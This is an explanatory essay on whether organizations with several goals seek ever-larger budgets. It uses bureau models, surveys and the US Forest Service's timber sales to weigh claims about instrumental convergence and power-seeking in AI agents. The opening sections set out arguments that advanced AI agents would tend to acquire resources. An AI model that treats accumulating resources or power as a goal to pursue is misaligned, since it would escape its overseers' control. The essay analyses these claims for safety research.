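# Do organizations with several goals keep growing their budgets, and what does that say about AI agents with several goals?

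## The question: do several goals curb the pursuit of resources?

Public agencies, universities and charities commonly serve several purposes, and many of them ask for a larger budget every year. A *mission-plural organization* is one whose mandate or charter gives it several distinct purposes, none of which is merely a means to another. A university that teaches and does research qualifies, but a steelworks that mines its own coal does not, because it mines the coal to make steel. More broadly, a *plural-goal agent* is any agent, human or artificial, whose choices are guided by several final goals, which are goals it pursues for their own sake. *Resource-seeking* means acting to obtain money, staff, authority or other means useful for many goals.

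People have drawn opposite lessons about artificial intelligence from organizations with several goals. Some see agencies with broad mandates that still press for more money, and infer that an AI agent with several goals would press for resources too. Others see that the same agencies accept limits, and infer that having several goals would restrain an AI agent. Organizations are useful evidence because their charters state their goals, and decades of accounts show what they asked for and what they got. They also count as agents in the same broad sense as AI systems, at least under the definition in *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), which includes anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals, such as a university.

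### Resources as a means to almost anything

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. *The Basic AI Drives*, an early statement of the thesis by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including a drive to acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, explained that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals, so even a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire them.

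The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the thesis more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug. He remarked that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. The example also shows that a means can be convergent without being something that agents try to maximize, since almost everyone files a return and nobody wants to file as many as possible.

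Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines power as roughly whatever is useful, in a given setting, to many different agents with many different aims. On that definition, there is little dispute that power is useful, but it remains unclear which agents will pursue it and how far.

These statements compare different agents. For example, an agent that wants to win at chess and an agent that wants clean rivers could both use money. The statements alone do not show what a single agent with both goals would do.

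### Why a second goal might pull either way

Having several goals could curb the pursuit of resources because the means to one goal can damage another. Thorstad (2024) writes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that cared only about money would have no such reason to hold back. Goals also compete for effort. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, reports that each added goal draws effort and attention away from the existing ones. An organization busy with internal disputes may have little energy left for expansion, though it might cut back on other activities instead.

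The opposite expectation is about as easy to argue for, because a second goal is another use for money. Omohundro considered a chess robot that must also play checkers, and argued that it would weigh the two in one utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is). Chess and checkers then compete for the robot's time, but both give it a reason to want more computing power.

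Conflict between goals can create a demand for resources. If two departments cannot agree on which of them should get the last million, a second million settles the dispute. *Content and process* lists accumulating excess resources among the ways organizations function with conflicts they never resolve. So the conflict that seemed likely to limit growth may be a motive for it. Which effect is larger depends on how the goals combine and on what "growth" means. Discussions of organizations often shift between much weaker and stronger claims about growth.

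### Growing, seeking growth and maximizing growth

An organization *grows* when its budget is larger at a later date than at an earlier one. The cause may lie wholly outside the organization. Its *sponsor*, the body that grants an agency its budget (usually a legislature), may give it a new duty it never asked for, or prices may rise. Growth may also reflect a *selection effect*, a pattern produced by which organizations or agents survive and get noticed rather than by what they aim at. A list of today's agencies omits those that shrank and closed, so the survivors will look like growers whatever their officials wanted.

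Evidence that an organization *seeks* growth has to come from its conduct, such as requests, lobbying and fundraising drives. Even quarrels over money are weak evidence. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) recalls a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly. The two heads seemed to agree on the objectives and did not appear "to be competing for empire", but they argued continually over how to divide funds between physical maintenance and play supervision. They argued because they pictured the same purpose differently. One saw a playground as a green oasis in a gray city, while the other saw it as a place where children play together under adult guidance.

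*Maximizing* is a much stronger claim again. *Budget maximization* means seeking the largest total budget obtainable, with no point at which more is unwanted. One well-known economic model of government bureaus assumes it. But a good deal of conduct that looks like it from one year to the next has a stopping point:

- Officials may care only about the *discretionary budget*, the part left after the minimum cost of the output promised for it. They would turn down a grant whose obligations cost more than it brings in.
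- A charity may be a *service maximizer*, raising funds until one more dollar of fundraising brings in exactly one more dollar of gifts. It stops while further appeals would still bring in money, because the money would no longer cover the appeals.

Evidence that organizations or people maximize is hard to find. Simon reviewed the aggregate data that economists had offered as proof that firms maximize profit, and found that all of it could be explained without maximizing. Demand curves, for instance, slope downward even if buyers follow much cruder rules. In his own theory, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive. Rising budgets are weak evidence for the same reason. A budget can rise because an organization wants as much as it can get, because it wants three percent more than last year, or because a generous legislature gives it more when it has no particular budget goal.

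Money can also influence an organization's goals. In *mission drift*, an organization's activities shift away from its declared purposes, often toward what brings in funds. After that, its budgets no longer show what the original purposes required.

Thorstad similarly separates three claims about AI: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. His first claim is about usefulness, while the first claim about organizations is about observed growth. In both cases, people often treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for the strongest one.

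### Four ways of having several goals

"Several goals" can mean at least four arrangements, and Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* contains most of what is needed to tell them apart.

In a *weighted sum*, the agent measures all its goals on one scale and trades them off, as Omohundro's chess-and-checkers robot does. Omohundro thought capable systems would be pushed toward this form because an agent without consistent preferences wastes its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and never be better off. But not every set of goals fits this form. Korinek and Balwit give the example of lexicographic preferences, where the smallest gain on one goal outranks any gain on another. They add that humans track several values that are in tension, and may act in ways that no utility function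 describes.

With *targets to be met*, the agent sets a satisfactory level for each goal and takes the first option it finds that reaches all of them. Simon, who called this *satisficing*, gave the example of a person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, which have no common unit of measure. Such goals are *satiable*, meaning that the agent can fully meet them, after which further resources add nothing. Even a cleverer agent can have good reason to satisfice. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) found that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing where the odds are known, but often highly effective where they are not.

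In the third arrangement, *constraints on one goal*, the agent maximizes one goal and the others set limits. Simon took his version from linear programming, a method for planning under limits. A wartime mobilization plan, for example, is feasible if it stays within the work force and the steel-making capacity, and optimal if it also does best among the feasible plans. If the maximized goal changes from "as much as possible" to "at least this much", it becomes another constraint and nothing is left to maximize. Whether a goal is maximized matters for the pursuit of resources because pursuing it can use up whatever resources remain once the constraints are met. The content of the constraints also matters, since a rule that every ward must have two nurses requires money, while a rule against taking money from tobacco firms removes a source of it.

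Last, an organization may be an *unsettled coalition* of people who want different things, with no settled set of goals. Richard Cyert and James March held this view of the business firm. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes them: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". Members join and stay in return for side payments, which can be money, authority or promises about policy. Gibbons imagines a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and organizations rather than finance and accounting. That promise is a side payment, and it also becomes one of the school's goals. Holding such a coalition together can take resources that no single member's goal would require.

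### An illustration with two goals

A small invented example shows how much these differences matter. An agent spends x on one goal and y on another and values the result at a√x + b√y. The weights a and b measure how much it cares about each goal. Because of the square roots, each further unit of spending on a goal adds less value than the one before. The total budget is B = x + y. Acquiring it places a burden of cB on the agent, in effort, lost time or favors owed.

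For any given B, the best division is in the proportion a² to b², and it yields √(a² + b²) · √B. The agent should then acquire more until the next unit adds exactly what it costs:

√(a² + b²) / (2√B) = c, which gives B = (a² + b²) / 4c².

With c = 0.05, this equals 100 × (a² + b²). The first three rows of the table apply the formula directly, and the others each change one feature of the set-up.

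| Goals | Budget sought |
|---|---|
| One open-ended goal (a = 1, b = 0) | 100 |
| A second, equal goal added (a = b = 1) | 200 |
| The same total concern split over two goals (a = b = ½) | 50 |
| Two targets only: x = 20 and y = 20 | 40 |
| One target of 20 and one open-ended goal of weight 1 | 120 |
| One open-ended goal, and a second goal that acquisition itself harms, doubling c to 0.10 | 25 |
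| Two departments with one open-ended goal each, each bearing half the cost of what it acquires | 800 |

All the rows but the first have two goals, and their budgets range from 25 to 800, so the number of goals alone doesn't determine the budget. It matters first whether a new goal is added to the old one or takes over part of its weight. With ten equal goals the gap widens, to a budget of 1,000 if the goals are added and 10 if they split the original weight. "The same total concern" can also be defined in more than one way. The table keeps the sum of the weights at 1. If one instead keeps a² + b² at 1, so that a given budget is worth as much to the two-goal agent as to the one-goal agent, the budget is 100, the same as with one goal.

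The restraint also depends on every goal being satiable, because a single open-ended goal can undo it. The agent with two targets stops at 40, assuming the targets are worth the resources they require, but the agent with one target and one open-ended goal goes on to 120. Targets can also move. Simon noted that aspirations tend to rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. If success raises both targets by 5 percent a year, the agent that began at 40 passes 200 in the thirty-third year.

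A fixed target also doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if acquiring resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. It would stop if acquiring resources had some downside, or if it followed a rule like Simon's that ends the search once the result is good enough.

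The cost of resources can matter more than the number of goals. Halving c raises the one-goal agent's budget from 100 to 400, while adding a second goal raises it only to 200. The two departments in the last row show how an organization can end up with this lower cost even if no one in it cares more about any goal. Each department gets the whole benefit of its own request but bears half the cost, so each asks for 400, whereas a single agent with the same two goals would ask for 200 in total. A coalition can also end up with a smaller budget than some of its members want. If every request needs the consent of someone who is content with 40, the budget stays at 40.

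## Government bureaus: the budget-maximizing model and its tests

The best-known model that assumes budget maximization comes from the American economist William Niskanen, who wanted a theory of government bureaus like the one economists already had for firms. He gave a short version in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and a fuller one in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971).

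Niskanen's starting point resembles instrumental convergence. He listed what a senior official may care about: salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, ease of managing the bureau and ease of making changes. All of these, he contended, rise with the bureau's total budget. An official who cares little about pay and a great deal about improving public services would therefore seek a larger budget too. He remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their budgets. If he was right, officials would seek larger budgets however many of these motives they have and however they weigh them.

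### A total output for a total budget

In Niskanen's model, a government bureau offers its sponsor a total output for a total budget, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse the whole package. It can't buy less when the price is high, as a shop's customer can. The sponsor also doesn't know what the bureau's services cost, while the bureau does.

Some invented figures show what follows. Suppose that an output of Q units is worth 200Q − Q² to the sponsor and that each unit costs 120 to produce. The first units are worth almost 200 each and later ones are worth less. The efficient output is the one at which the next unit is worth exactly what it costs:

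200 − 2Q = 120, which gives Q = 40.

Those 40 units are worth 6,400 and cost 4,800. A sponsor that knew the cost would buy them for 4,800 and be 1,600 better off.

An official who wants the largest possible budget does something else. The most that the sponsor will pay for any package is its full value, 200Q − Q², which peaks at 10,000 when Q is 100. But 100 units cost 12,000, so the official could not deliver them. The largest output that the sponsor's payment can cover is where value and cost are equal:

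200Q − Q² = 120Q, which gives Q = 80 and a budget of 9,600.

The last of these 80 units costs 120 and is worth only about 40 to the sponsor. The sponsor still accepts because the gain on the first 40 units offsets the loss on the second 40, making the whole package worth exactly what the sponsor pays. A well-informed sponsor would ask for a smaller package at a fair price. According to Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau prevents this by exaggerating the cost of every smaller output.

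This bureau produces each unit as cheaply as possible, so a cost review would find nothing to cut. Its only problem is that it produces too many units. If the unit cost falls to 80, however, the official stops at 100 units, because the sponsor would pay nothing for more, and collects 10,000 for services that cost 8,000. Niskanen called the difference "fat". He did not expect such a bureau to help find it, since its officials gain nothing by learning or revealing their true costs.

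With a unit cost of 120, a private monopolist selling at a single price would produce 20 units and a competitive industry 40. The bureau's 80 units are four times the monopolist's output and twice the competitive industry's. These ratios are the upper limits of Niskanen's prediction, according to *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (Conybeare, 1984).

Conybeare points out that the model is a theory of how large spending is and does not by itself explain why government grows, though it is often cited for that purpose. In the example, the budget stays at 9,600 year after year unless the sponsor's valuation or the cost changes. If the sponsor comes to value the first units at 220 instead of 200, the efficient output rises from 40 to 50, the bureau's output from 80 to 100, and its budget from 9,600 to 12,000. Officials therefore have a strong reason to raise demand, and Niskanen expected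 them to spend a significant part of their time on promotion. They might cite a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the sponsor must meet whatever it costs. But the budget would rise by the same 2,400 if the valuation rose because voters began to want more of the service, without any promotion by officials.

### What officials can spend freely

The official with a budget of 9,600 has a large organization but spends the whole budget on producing the 80 units of output, so nothing remains for extra staff, better offices or favored projects. In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger revised the model, drawing on earlier work about managers of firms who seek profits they can spend as they like. In their version, the official values the discretionary budget, which is the money left after paying for the output.

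Niskanen accepted the correction in a 1975 article. According to graduate students' notes on the article (Wikisum's *Niskanen*), he now held that officials maximize objectives that depend on the discretionary budget.

In the example, the discretionary budget is 200Q − Q² − 120Q, or 80Q − Q², which is largest at an output of 40. An official who maximizes only the discretionary budget therefore produces the efficient amount. The total budget is 6,400, of which 4,800 covers the cost and 1,600 is left over. The bureau is much smaller than before, but the sponsor is no better off, since it still pays the full value of what it gets.

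Most officials presumably care about both the size of the service and the money they can spend freely. One way to represent an official who weighs them equally is to have the official maximize their product, Q × (80Q − Q²). The best output is then about 53, with a budget of about 7,800 and 1,400 left over. If w is the share of weight on output and the rest is on the discretionary budget, the general result is

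Q = 80 / (2 − w).

This gives 40 when w is zero, 53 when it is one half and 80 when it is one. Any concern for output takes the bureau past the efficient size of 40, and any concern for free money keeps it below Niskanen's 80. The two motives together therefore moderate expansion without ending it. The reason is that one is best served at a smaller output than the other, not the number of motives. If every motive had risen with total budget, as Niskanen supposed in 1968, the official would have chosen 80 however many motives there were.

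### A sponsor that bargains back

Besides a budget-maximizing official, Niskanen's model assumes a remarkably passive sponsor, which reveals the most it would pay for every possible output and then lets the bureau choose. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that budgets are joint decisions and that the legislature makes the final one. They kept Niskanen's official but made the sponsor harder to deal with.

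Their sponsor is a legislative committee that pays a flat price per unit and decides for itself how many units to buy. They took the idea from cases such as a controversy over American aircraft for close air support. Each type of aircraft had a price, such as $4.6 million for a Harrier, and the committee seemed able to order as many or as few as it wanted.

At any price p, the committee in the example buys until the next unit is worth no more than p, so p = 200 − 2Q. A flat price of 100 would bring in the largest budget, 5,000 for 50 units, but the official could not deliver them because each unit costs 120. An official who knows how the committee buys therefore does best by quoting the true cost of 120. The committee then buys 40 units for 4,800, half the budget that the same official would get from Niskanen's sponsor.

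The table compares these cases. The last row is based on Miller and Moe's remark that an official who values slack behaves like a profit-seeking contractor, and on the assumption that the official knows how much the committee will buy at each price.

| What the official seeks | What the sponsor can do | Output | Budget | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total budget | Accept or refuse a package | 80 | 9,600 | 0 |
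| Largest discretionary budget | Accept or refuse a package | 40 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Output and discretionary budget equally | Accept or refuse a package | 53 | 7,800 | 1,400 |
| Largest total budget | Choose the quantity at a flat price | 40 | 4,800 | 0 |
| Largest discretionary budget | Choose the quantity at a flat price | 20 | 3,200 | 800 |

The officials in the first and fourth rows have the same motive, but one gets a budget of 9,600 and the other gets 4,800. An observer who saw only the smaller budget might think that official didn't want a large one.

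The outcome also depends on what each side knows about the other, and legislators do better when they conceal their demand from officials. Suppose the unit cost is lower, at 60, so that the efficient output is 70. An official who knows the committee's demand maximizes the budget by claiming a cost of 100 and selling 50 units for 5,000, which makes the service too small. If the committee conceals its demand and makes the bureau quote first, the official does best by reporting the true cost, and the committee buys 70 units for 4,200.

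Miller and Moe also found that Niskanen's result holds again if the committee's members value the service far more than the rest of the legislature does, show the official how much they would buy, and put the outcome to the full legislature as a single yes-or-no vote. Niskanen thought such committees were common. Miller and Moe doubted it, because studies of budgeting had described the appropriations committees as frugal, although some evidence suggested that enthusiasts for the services had recently won more of the seats. Either way, the legislature chose the arrangement, and Miller and Moe concluded that the legislature deserves more of the blame for oversized government than the bureaus do.

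A sponsor's position also depends on what it gets if it rejects the bureau's offer. In Niskanen's model, it gets nothing. If it instead has a fallback, such as a rival bureau, that would leave it 700 better off, the official must offer a package at least that good, and the largest such package is 70 units with a budget of 8,400. If the fallback is an efficient rival that would leave the sponsor 1,600 better off, output drops to 40 units and the budget to 4,800. Niskanen favored competition among bureaus for much the same reason, and complained that reformers liked to merge bureaus with similar outputs.

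Carroll (1993), in *The Effects of Multiple Objectives in the Theory of Public Sector Supply*, combined the aims of legislators and officials in one model. Output in the model depends on the relative weight of the two sides' interests. Models in which one side makes all the decisions, including Niskanen's, are special cases.

### Several motives are not several missions

The "multiple objectives" in Carroll's title are those of individual legislators and officials, as are the motives that Migué and Bélanger added. These personal motives are different from an agency's missions. Officials in a bureau that only inspects bridges may have several motives, while the head of a department with ten statutory purposes may care only about the total budget. Evidence that mixed motives moderate officials therefore does not show that having several missions moderates an agency.

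In Niskanen's model, a second mission mainly gives a bureau a second service to sell to its sponsor. Two identical services with the figures used above bring in 19,200, exactly twice the budget for one. If the services differ, a bureau that provides both can get a larger budget than two separate bureaus would get in total. Suppose one service costs 120 a unit and the other 60, and the sponsor values each at 200Q − Q² as before. Two separate bureaus would produce 80 and 100 units, with budgets of 9,600 and 10,000, and the second would have 4,000 left after covering its costs. A merged bureau that can move money between the services would use part of that 4,000 to expand the first service to 100 units as well. Its total budget would be 20,000, against 19,600 for the two separate bureaus.

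Niskanen wrote only briefly about bureaus with many products, such as the Department of Defense. He expected them to economize on services whose size is limited by cost, and to make sure that costs used up the whole obtainable budget on the others. He later examined whether mergers affected the appropriations of American bureaus over time. According to Conybeare, some merged bureaus got larger budgets than they would have had separately. Niskanen took this as a sign that size brings bargaining power, but pooling money between services could also explain it. Since the effect appeared only in some cases, it can't support a general rule about agencies with several missions.

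The calculation also assumes that the missions don't interfere with each other. If progress on one made the other less valuable to the sponsor, the merged bureau would get less than 20,000.

### Tests on spending

McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, presented what he called the first direct tests of Niskanen's ideas. The tests relied on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one percent.

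Suppose the elasticity for some service is one half. If the bureau cut its output by 1 percent, the sponsor would pay about 2 percent more for each remaining unit, and the total budget would rise. A bureau that wanted the largest budget and had the power to get it would keep cutting output until further cuts no longer raised its budget, which happens when the elasticity reaches one. So if powerful budget maximizers run public services, the measured elasticities should be one or more.

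Conybeare reports that McGuire found 19 elasticities in the three studies that gave usable figures, and only 6 were above one. Taken at face value, most of the services were larger than a budget maximizer would have made them. The exceptions in this literature included state spending on local education and on health and hospitals, and local spending on municipal courts. McGuire also tested the model's prediction about public agencies' demand for labor, and existing research did not support it either.

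McGuire suggested that the result may arise because most of the studies covered local governments, whose sponsors may know more and take a larger part in budget decisions than the sponsors of federal bureaus. This is a serious limitation because the test examines two assumptions at once, that officials want the largest budget and that they can impose it. For example, the official with a unit cost of 60 who faced a committee that concealed its demand was a pure budget maximizer, but sold 70 units at a price of 60, where the elasticity is only 0.43. Low elasticities are therefore evidence against bureaus having the power to impose their budgets, but much weaker evidence about what officials want.

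Total public spending is even harder to interpret. Kiewiet (1991) discusses its growth in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, a chapter in *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, edited by Blais and Dion (1991). He cites an analysis by the economist Thomas Borcherding, who related the growth of government to income, wealth and population. Borcherding concluded that rising public demand could account for only about half of that growth. The other half is what his analysis left unexplained, so it can't be assigned to ambitious officials. Legislators, suppliers and rising costs could all have contributed.

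### What officials say they want

Surveys test the motive more directly. In 1996 and 1997, the political scientist Julie Dolan surveyed and interviewed members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers of the US federal government, and compared their views on spending with the public's. She found that the executives preferred less spending than the public in most areas (*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, 2002).

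Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reported that the executives were more likely than the public to want more spending on only two of the survey's 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an executive in, say, the Department of Transportation has no selfish reason to want a larger Social Security budget and might well prefer a smaller one that left more for roads. Executives' preferences for their own departments are better evidence, and Dolan found restraint there too. Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all within the department's area, and they rated public schools as more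 deserving of an increase.

Dolan cautioned that members of the public often call for more spending on particular programs while complaining that government wastes money, and that executives know more than the public about current budgets and what is politically possible. An official who wants less spending than the public does may also still want more than the department now has, so the study is stronger evidence against the claim that officials want unlimited budgets than against the claim that they want larger ones.

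*Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) used eight surveys of the heads of American state agencies, conducted between 1964 and 1998, to examine how much they wanted their own agencies to expand. Answers in any one year ranged from no expansion to a great deal, and they shifted over the decades. A substantial proportion of the heads wanted no expansion of their own agency's programs and spending, or none in the state's overall budget. If their answers were sincere, officials who wanted no increase were not maximizing their budgets. The surveys are also consistent with many heads wanting growth, so it would be just as wrong to say that agency heads in general are content with what they have.

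Niskanen had argued that even public-spirited officials would seek large budgets. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (Burke, 2006) found instead that state agency heads who cared more about the broad public interest, accountability and openness tended to have lower aspirations for growth. One explanation is that officials who consider the whole public count taxes and other agencies' needs as costs, which officials devoted to a single program may ignore. Openness also gives the sponsor some of the cost information that, in Niskanen's model, the bureau would otherwise keep to itself.

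All of this evidence depends on what officials told researchers, and managers have some reason to sound prudent. *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants* (Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that had nearly 1,000 high-level officials in Pakistan make choices instead. Each picked two top priorities from a list of nine, such as health care or education, and divided resources between them. The researchers varied how much of one priority an official had to give up to get more of the other.

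The officials' choices were generally consistent with maximizing a single function of the two priorities, so people with several public goals can choose about as coherently as someone with one. Another version of the paper, *The Policy Preferences of Deputy Ministers*, adds that most of the officials treated their two priorities as complements, meaning they tried to keep them in balance rather than putting everything into whichever was cheaper. But the researchers had fixed the resources and the officials could not ask for more, so the experiment doesn't show whether having two goals makes officials seek a larger budget than having one would.

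### Reshaping the bureau and protecting its turf

If many officials don't want the largest budget, they may want something that a larger budget would not bring them. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy developed this idea in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985). Earlier theorists had disagreed about how strongly officials seek larger budgets. Anthony Downs (*Inside Bureaucracy*, 1967) thought they do so only up to a point, because they are also cautious and have other aims. Niskanen recognized no limit except the budget that others would allow the bureau. Dunleavy thought both had been vague about what officials gain and had treated every agency as a simple hierarchy that delivers its own services.

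The budget-maximizing model is ambiguous because "budget" can mean two things. A ministry's bureau budget is roughly what it spends on its own operations, while its program budget also includes money it passes on to other public bodies. If a housing ministry gets an extra billion and hands all of it to local councils, its program budget grows by a billion, but its officials may gain nothing and have more paperwork to check. Dunleavy observed that Downs and Niskanen both switched between the two meanings without noticing.

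Bureau officials also face a collective action problem. A larger budget benefits many of them whether or not they helped to win it, but those who campaign for it use up their own time and goodwill. Suppose an increase is worth 1,000 to an official whose efforts have a 2 percent chance of deciding the matter. The expected gain from campaigning is 20, so an official who values the time and goodwill required at more than 20 does nothing. The junior staff who would gain most from new posts and promotions have the least influence, and the senior officials with the most influence may gain little.

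Dunleavy's alternative is *bureau-shaping*, in which senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of the organization. They want to run small, expert units that advise ministers and make policy, and are glad to leave routine work and large payrolls to other agencies or contractors. They may therefore support a reorganization that cuts their bureau's staff and budget.

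Dunleavy gives some figures that are consistent with deliberate reshaping of the bureaucracy. Between 1959 and 1978, the share of American federal employees in the bottom four of eighteen pay grades fell from 40 to 21 percent, while the share in the top five grew from 6.5 to 14 percent. Over about the same period, the total number of employees rose only from 2.24 to 2.48 million, a falling share of the labor force. The mix of grades therefore changed far more than the number of employees. But inflated job titles or the disappearance of clerical work could have produced the same change, so the figures don't show that it was deliberate.

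His example from British public housing is more telling, because a moderate cut in the program gave the architects employed by local authorities more interesting work. In 1966–67, at the height of a building boom, these architects designed only half of the new homes, and private architects and contractors designed the rest. By 1973 the program was half the size, and the authorities' architects designed three quarters of it. In Birmingham, the council's architects had spent the late 1960s mainly drafting and supervising contracts, but by the mid-1970s they had regained control of most of the design.

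In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a different reason for refusing growth. He argued that agency heads prize autonomy, meaning a jurisdiction that no one else seriously disputes, and that new tasks can endanger it even when they come with money. His best-known example is the FBI, which for many years under J. Edgar Hoover resisted taking responsibility for narcotics cases. Drug work would have brought more agents and a larger budget, but it would also have exposed the agents to bribery, and a scandal could have damaged the reputation that the bureau's independence depended on.

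Wilson's view addresses missions more directly than the economic models do. He held that an executive who wants autonomy should avoid tasks that are far from the agency's central mission or that create divided or hostile constituencies. Officials may therefore see an added purpose as a threat, where Niskanen would have expected them to welcome it. Still, refusing a task does not show that an official wants few resources. Authority is also a resource, and Hoover gave up some money to keep more authority. Only agencies that can choose their tasks can follow this strategy. If an agency's governing statutes already assign it several purposes, each with its own supporters, it has to accept them.

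## The US Forest Service: one agency with several legal purposes

The US Forest Service has several statutory purposes. An 1897 law set up the national forests to protect the forest itself, secure good water flows and supply timber. The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960 then directed the agency to manage them for outdoor recreation, range (grazing land), timber, watershed, and wildlife and fish. The agency's own professionals wrote much of that Act, according to Apple (1997) in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests*. The Act lists the purposes without ranking them and treats none as merely a means to another, so the Forest Service is a mission-plural organization.

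Congress kept adding to the Forest Service's duties. It created a system of protected wilderness in 1964, and in 1974 and 1976 it required the agency to write long-range plans with public participation. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 also required the agency to protect soil, scenery and the diversity of plants and animals. These purposes often conflict. For example, the agency can't allow a stand of trees to be clear-cut and also keep it as wilderness.

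In practice, the Forest Service put timber first for decades. Biber (2009) recounts in *Too Many Things to Do* that the agency kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s, often causing substantial environmental harm. In a 1990 survey, its own employees said it focused heavily on timber.

### How selling timber at a loss could pay

In *Reforming the Forest Service* (1988), the forestry consultant Randal O'Toole argued that the agency favored timber because of the way Congress funded it. He began with two national forests in North Carolina that reported $1.8 million in timber receipts for 1985. Most of that was the value of roads that timber buyers had built, and the agency kept almost $400,000 of the rest. The US Treasury received $380,000 but owed local counties $462,000, so it lost roughly $80,000 before counting the $1.7 million the forests had spent on timber sales.

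The losses came from a set of rules, the most important of which dates from the Knutson-Vandenberg Act of 1930. Timber is sold by the thousand board feet, a board foot being a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick. In the 1980s, a sale worked as follows:

1. Congress gave the agency money to arrange the sale, so the agency did not have to recover that cost from the buyer.
2. Foresters estimated what the timber was worth and what it would cost to replant the land. The minimum bid was the timber's value or the replanting cost plus 50 cents per thousand board feet, whichever was greater.
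3. The agency kept the replanting money, usually between $5 and $30 per thousand board feet. After 1976 it could also keep money for other work, such as improving wildlife habitat, if the winning bid was high enough.
4. The counties received 25 percent of the gross receipts, including the part that the agency kept. The Treasury got the remainder, which could be negative.
5. When local staff spent the replanting money, the supervisor's office, the regional office and Washington each took a share for overhead.

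Under these rules, the agency's income depended on how much land it had to replant, whether or not a timber sale made a profit. O'Toole illustrated the effect with two stands of a million board feet each. One is worth $100 per thousand board feet. The other is worth minus $80 per thousand, because logging and hauling the trees would cost a buyer more than the wood would sell for. Each stand would cost $9,500 to replant.

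| | Good stand sold alone | Both stands sold together |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Kept for replanting | $9,500 | $19,000 |
| Paid to counties | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Left for the Treasury | $65,500 | −$4,000 |

(The last cell of O'Toole's printed table is minus $3,000 because the table lists $18,000 for replanting, while his text has $19,000.) Bundling the stands gives the agency $9,500 more and costs the counties and the Treasury a combined $89,500. A profit-seeking owner would leave the second stand alone, but an agency that wanted the largest budget would sell both.

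Replanting money has to pay for replanting, but O'Toole argued that officials wanted more of it because part of it went to overhead. The replanting fund and similar funds came to $200 million in 1986. About $50 million of that went to overhead, and on some forests the share was as high as half. This overhead money is close to the discretionary budget in the revised version of Niskanen's model. The higher offices could collect it only when someone in the field did the work, and they planned their own budgets years ahead assuming it would arrive. Foresters in California told a Forest Service employee that they often felt pressure to plant, thin and spray even where they saw no need. The employee estimated that 15 percent of the herbicide spraying over five years had been unnecessary.

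### Budget-seeking or a belief in timber?

Bundling was common. O'Toole calculated that about 40 percent of the timber sold from western national forests in 1983 had a negative appraised value, though he acknowledged that some appraisals may have been too low. In thirteen New Mexico sales that combined gentle and steep slopes, the steep parts cost taxpayers over $900,000 and added almost $100,000 to the agency's replanting deposits.

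But officials who simply believed in producing timber would have bundled sales too, because it was the only way to sell the poorer trees. Fort (1989), in *Book Review*, notes that O'Toole considered this explanation, under the name "timber primacy", but preferred budget maximization. O'Toole's evidence fits both explanations. In 1984 the agency's chief urged regional foresters to make sales more economically viable, and one regional office responded by telling staff in its forests to put valuable species into sales with a lot of low-value timber. An official could have given that order to help sawmills, to keep up the harvest or to protect the budget.

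A timber sale in Georgia called Adline Branch makes it easier to tell the motives apart. The forest's staff had estimated replanting costs at almost exactly the minimum bid, and another $12,000 for wildlife habitat was to come from anything bid above that. The timber sold for about $41,000 above its appraised value. The timber staff then raised their estimate of replanting costs by $41,000, which left almost nothing for wildlife or the Treasury. Raising the estimate after the sale could not produce more timber, but it did give the timber staff more money. This is only one sale, however, and O'Toole chose it as a particularly stark example.

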